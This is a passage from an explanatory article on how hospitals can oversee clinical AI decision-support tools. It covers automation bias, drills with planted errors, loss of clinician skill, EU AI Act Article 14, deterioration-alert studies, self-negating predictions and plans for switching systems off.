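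Agreement between the reviewer and the model can also be misleading. The back pain tool predicted where clinicians had referred earlier patients, so a clinician with the same habits will approve most of its suggestions. An explanation of which inputs moved the prediction would not reveal the problem. Doctors barely corrected the cost algorithm's racial gap.

Review, like referral, works better when the clinician knows something that isn't in the record, so a nurse might phone the patient to ask about breathlessness.

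### Designing the review

One common proposal is to have clinicians record their own judgement before the software shows its advice. This makes them think about the patient first, and it lets the hospital check later how often the advice changed a decision and whether the change was for better or worse.

The most direct test of this idea comes from outside medicine. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people online to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some versions of the task made people think before relying on the AI, for instance by asking for their own answer first. People using these versions followed wrong advice less often than people who got the advice with a simple explanation. But they liked the most effective versions least, so such designs may be hard to introduce on a busy ward.

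Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, found that physicians revise their initial decisions after seeing AI assistance, so both good and bad advice can affect the final decision. Since recording a first judgement takes time, a hospital could require it in a random share of cases and skip it in emergencies.

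Another aid is to show clinicians which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians trained in AI judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained clinically significant errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating was the average of assessments by three language models from different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

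This is an encouraging result for an inexpensive intervention, but the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and nothing would have led the three checking models to make the same ones. If all the models had learned from records that miss the same patients, the light could be green for a bad recommendation. The trial also doesn't show whether the physicians thought harder or just followed the traffic light.

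Hospitals could test their own reviewers by planting errors in the AI's recommendations. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a realistic set-up. Intensive-care doctors examined a mannequin, reviewed the data for six simulated sepsis patients, and prescribed fluids and vasopressors for the next hour. Some of the AI recommendations were unsafe. Doctors who tried out the cases beforehand agreed with 93% of the researchers' ratings of the recommendations as safe or unsafe.

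A hospital that ran such a drill every year would know what share of unsafe recommendations its staff catch. The drill should include a few proxy errors, such as a low risk score for a patient nobody has tested. Staff will probably miss most of these, and managers who rely on clinician review should see that result.

### Loss of skill

Review also depends on clinicians who can do the work without the software. In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer, during colonoscopy. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards.

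The study covered 1,443 patients but was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. Colonoscopy is also a visual task that doctors repeat many times a week, so skill at diagnosing sepsis may not fade in the same way. Still, a drop of 6 percentage points is a good reason for hospitals to check for a similar loss of skill among their own clinicians.

Loss of skill would also weaken audits, which depend on clinicians' own judgement. If clinicians gradually adopt the model's patterns, agreement between the two will rise without the model improving. Doing some of the work without AI keeps clinicians in practice and gives the hospital independent judgements to compare with the model's outputs.

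### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require companies to design high-risk AI, which includes many clinical decision-support systems, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The article also calls for measures to help them stay aware of automation bias.

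High-risk systems include AI for emergency triage, and medical devices that need assessment by an outside body. Companies originally had to comply by 2 August 2026 for triage systems and 2 August 2027 for the devices. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A separate European Commission proposal from December 2025 would regulate medical devices mainly under their own legislation, so Article 14 may never apply to them directly.

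The results from the trained doctors in Pakistan suggest that awareness is a weak safeguard. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a hospital could have a stop button and a training course while its reviewers approve nearly everything. Regulators could check whether the oversight works by asking for the results of drills with planted errors.

The requirement to understand a system's limits could be more valuable, if regulators read it to include knowing which label the system predicts.

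### Judging the system by its patients

A hospital can detect problems that no single reviewer can, provided that it collects evidence about the intended outcome. It should therefore continue the chart reviews and random audits described earlier for as long as it uses the system. It should report the results separately for each patient group, along with how often clinicians test that group, because a low recorded rate of disease may only reflect a lack of testing.

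Hospitals also log how often clinicians override the system, but the override rate alone reveals little. Suppose two hospitals each get 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations overridden | 45 | 108 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 75 | 12 |
| Override rate | 12% | 12% |

Clinicians at the first hospital catch three quarters of the errors, while those at the second catch about an eighth, no better than overriding at random. To tell the two hospitals apart, independent clinicians have to review a sample of both accepted and overridden recommendations. They should judge what was best for the patient instead of relying on the recorded label.

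Even a good audit cannot show whether the system improves patients' outcomes. A randomised trial is the most reliable way to find out, and a staged rollout can be nearly as reliable. Duke University introduced its deterioration alerts one hospital at a time, according to DIHI, the university's health innovation institute. If the order of hospitals in such a rollout is random, those still waiting provide a fair comparison over the same months. Duke's software updates each patient's risk every 20 minutes, and after an alert it sends no more for six hours so that staff don't tire of them.

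When a hospital has already switched on an alert everywhere, it can estimate the alert's effect by comparing patients just above and just below the threshold. If a score of 60 triggers the alert, patients who score 59 and 60 are about equally ill, but staff get an alert only for those who score 60. A sudden change in outcomes at 60 is probably due to the alert. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

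*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) evaluated alerts to clinicians in a study of 9,938 patients at one American academic hospital. The alerts came from the Epic Deterioration Index, a score for the risk that a patient will suddenly get worse, and prompted nurses and physicians to follow a joint procedure. The intervention lowered the share of patients with an escalation in care by 10.4 percentage points.

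The design is strong for patients near the threshold, though it can't show what the alert does for much sicker ones. The outcome is a bigger concern because it partly depends on staff decisions. An escalation could be a cardiac arrest, a transfer to intensive care, or a call that staff chose to make to the hospital's rapid response team. Fewer calls may mean that fewer patients deteriorated, or that nurses and physicians handled more cases themselves.

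### Automatic alerts at eleven hospitals

A New Jersey study by Nahass and colleagues (2026) used the same index and followed 23,132 high-risk patients at eleven hospitals. Software updated each patient's score every 15 minutes and automatically alerted the rapid response team when a patient reached the highest risk category. Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients* reports that deaths in hospital fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. Staff activated the team in 37.5% of stays, up from 25.3%, with no significant increase in transfers to intensive care.

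The death rate is the right outcome to measure, but the study's design makes it hard to tell what lowered it. The hospitals trained staff at the same time, and co-author Andy Anderson told Chief Healthcare Executive (2026) that adopting the system "identified the need to organize our rapid response teams". Another author, Stephen O'Mahony, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". A hospital that only switches on the alert should therefore not expect the same result.

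The patients before and after the change also differed. The odds of death were 24% lower after the change in the raw figures, but 18% lower after adjusting for patients' risk. Unrecorded differences could explain more of the drop. If the score determined who counted as high-risk, more frequent checks of vital signs may also have added milder cases to that group, the same problem as in the before-and-after study of Epic's sepsis alert.

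Randomised evidence on such alerts is mixed. NEJM Journal Watch summarises a trial of a different system, based on nurses' notes, in 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. In units with the system, 0.55% of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95% in the others, a difference of one death per 250 patients. Nurses' notes may partly reflect their own worry, which is useful to doctors who are not on the unit. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* is smaller and older, but it tested a system closer to the New Jersey one because its alerts also went to a rapid response team. Among 571 patients, 17.8% of those with alerts and 18.2% of those without went to intensive care.

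The New Jersey result is therefore plausible, but random assignment would have made it much stronger, and there were enough patients to do it. A trial that randomised individual patients would need roughly 1,300 in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 23.1% to 18.6%. Randomising whole hospitals would require more patients.

The hospitals made good use of a pilot. Becker's Hospital Review reports that before the wider rollout, a committee at the main hospital checked how often alerts fired, and for whom. The committee found the system oversensitive, so it set the top alert level at a score of 60 and sent those alerts to the response team instead of the patient's usual doctor or nurse. Anderson also says the results "basically held up" across patients of different ages, ethnic groups and incomes. This matters because 48.6% of patients in the study belonged to minority groups.

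### How a useful alert distorts its own statistics

An alert that works changes the data that hospitals use to monitor it. Suppose an alert flags 100 of 1,000 patients. Without treatment, 40 of those 100 would have a cardiac arrest, as would 18 of the other 900. The response team then visits flagged patients and prevents half of their arrests.

| | Before staff act on the alerts | After |
|---|---|---|
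| Arrests among the 100 flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Arrests among the other 900 | 18 | 18 |
| Share of all arrests that the alert flagged | 69% | 53% |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.72 |

The alert now prevents 20 arrests, but a manager who looks only at the last two rows will think it is failing. Retraining on the later data could make things worse, because the new model would estimate these 100 patients' risk at 20%. If the hospital alerts staff at 30%, the team will stop visiting them, and 40 will have arrests again.

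Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call such predictions self-negating. Their example is a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and then gives them extra care. They also review a formal measure of error, called performative risk, which allows for both self-negating and self-fulfilling predictions:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ is the model's parameters, ℓ is the loss and z is a patient's data. D(θ) is the distribution of patients' data once the model is in use. Ordinary training treats this distribution as fixed.

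A low performative risk doesn't mean that a model helps patients, just as a high AUROC didn't in the radiotherapy example. Performative risk measures how well a model predicts outcomes that its own deployment has influenced. A hospital needs to know whether patients are better off with the model deployed.

The response to alerts may make the Epic index look more or less accurate than it is. According to The Hospitalist, the index predicts a combined outcome of death, cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or activation of the rapid response team. In New Jersey the alerts went to that team. When the team's visit counts as an activation, the alert has caused the event it predicted, and the index looks more accurate. If the team prevents a predicted death, the index looks less accurate. The AUROC therefore could not be used to determine whether patients were benefiting.

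A hospital can avoid the distortion by hiding the alerts for a random sample of patients, as the smaller trial did. These patients get the usual care, so their records show how well the model predicts events when its alerts don't influence treatment. Comparing their outcomes with everyone else's shows whether the alerts help. Once there is strong evidence that they do, hiding them becomes hard to justify, and the hospital can instead randomise patients between the current version and a proposed update.

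### Estimating the effect of an update without a trial

Vendors may update their models more often than hospitals can run trials. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, offer a partial substitute, published in July. Their method uses data from an earlier trial, or from before the hospital had any AI, to calculate the best and worst average outcomes that a new model could plausibly produce. It makes three main assumptions:

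1. A correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one.
2. Clinicians put more trust in a more accurate model, which can only help when its prediction is right and can only harm when it is wrong.
3. If the model raises no alert, clinicians act as they would without it.

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients from before it used AI and has since established each patient's true diagnosis. The new model would have raised alerts for 60 patients with the disease and 40 without it.

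| Patients | Survived without AI | Worst case with the model | Best case with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 with no alert | 891 | 891 | 891 |
| 60 with a correct alert | 42 | 42 | 60 |
| 40 with a false alert | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| Total | 971 | 933 | 989 |

Survival under the new model could therefore be anywhere from 93.3% to 98.9%, compared with 97.1% now. Most of this range comes from the false alerts, because the method has no data on them and its lower bound assumes that all 40 patients die. Trial data can narrow the range. If an earlier model raised the same false alerts and was at least as accurate for those patients, their actual survival rate replaces the assumed rate of zero.

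Zhang and colleagues tested the method in simulations based on an experiment with bail decisions in American courts. For a retrained model, they estimated that the average outcome was between 0.616 and 0.737 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true value was 0.728. The true value lay within the estimated range in all five simulations. An earlier method's range was three times as wide, but a range of 12 percentage points is still too wide to detect a benefit the size of New Jersey's 4.5 percentage points.

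The method doesn't solve the feedback problem, because it assumes that predictions don't change the true label. This assumption is reasonable for a model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray, since somebody can check the diagnosis later, but it fails for an alert meant to prevent the event it predicts.

Proxy misalignment can also break the first assumption. The cost algorithm could correctly predict low spending for a sick patient and so exclude them from the care programme, while an overestimate would have got them a nurse. Zhang and colleagues provide a test for such failures that compares two models from the same trial, using only patients for whom one model was right and the other wrong. If these patients did better with the model that was wrong about them, the assumption is false.

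The test is meant to check the bounds, but hospitals could also use it to look for a bad label. If patients fare better when the model predicts its label incorrectly, the label is probably the wrong target. A model that passes may still have a bad label, because the test can refute the assumption but not confirm it.

### Sharing reports of errors

Some faults are too rare for one hospital to recognise. In August 2026 ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, expanded its Problem Reporting Network to collect and investigate errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI in patient care. Pennic (2026), in *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions*, notes that the industry had no central system for tracking these incidents.

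ECRI also surveyed 124 hospital leaders responsible for quality, safety, risk and compliance. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. Another 35% were unsure. The survey is small and doesn't measure how often AI makes mistakes, but so many unsure answers suggest that many hospitals have no good way to find out.

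A reporting network should work well for sudden malfunctions, such as an update that makes software misread a drug's units. Several hospitals might each report one odd case, and ECRI could connect them. The network will be worse at finding proxy errors, because somebody has to notice that an output is wrong before reporting it. The cost algorithm ranked patients as designed, so there was no malfunction to report. ECRI could improve its chances of finding proxy errors by inviting reports about patterns, such as a group of patients whose scores seem too low, and by asking each hospital which label the software was trained to predict.

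### Switching a system off

Any clinician should be free to disregard the software for a particular patient. Suspending it for everyone is a decision for the hospital, which should always have a senior clinician on duty who can do this and who had no part in buying the system. The vendor needs a way to withdraw a faulty version from all its customers, but, as the opioid alert showed, it should not be the only one able to stop the software. Restarting the software deserves more caution than stopping it, so a committee that includes patients and the people who run the audits should decide whether to do so.

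The hospital should agree in advance on what evidence calls for which response, before anyone has a reputation or a budget to defend.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| A malfunction, such as scores attached to the wrong patients | Suspend at once |
| An audit shows that the score understates illness in one group | Stop relying on it to rule out illness or deny care in that group, and start work on a better label |
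| More deaths with the system than without it in a trial | Suspend when the difference passes a limit set before the trial |
| A falling AUROC or a rising override rate | Investigate, but do not suspend for this reason alone |

People without a stake in the system should review the trial results as they come in, as independent monitoring boards do for drug trials. Regulators that adopt alignment plausibility, the standard that Williams and colleagues proposed, could ask to see the monitoring plan before approving a product.

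Suspending an alert unnecessarily can also lead to deaths. If an alert prevents one death per 250 admissions, as in the trial with 74 units, a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would have about three more deaths for each month without it. The plan should set a deadline for reviewing any suspension and say what staff will do in the meantime, such as checking vital signs more often. Staff should practise these measures while the software is still running.
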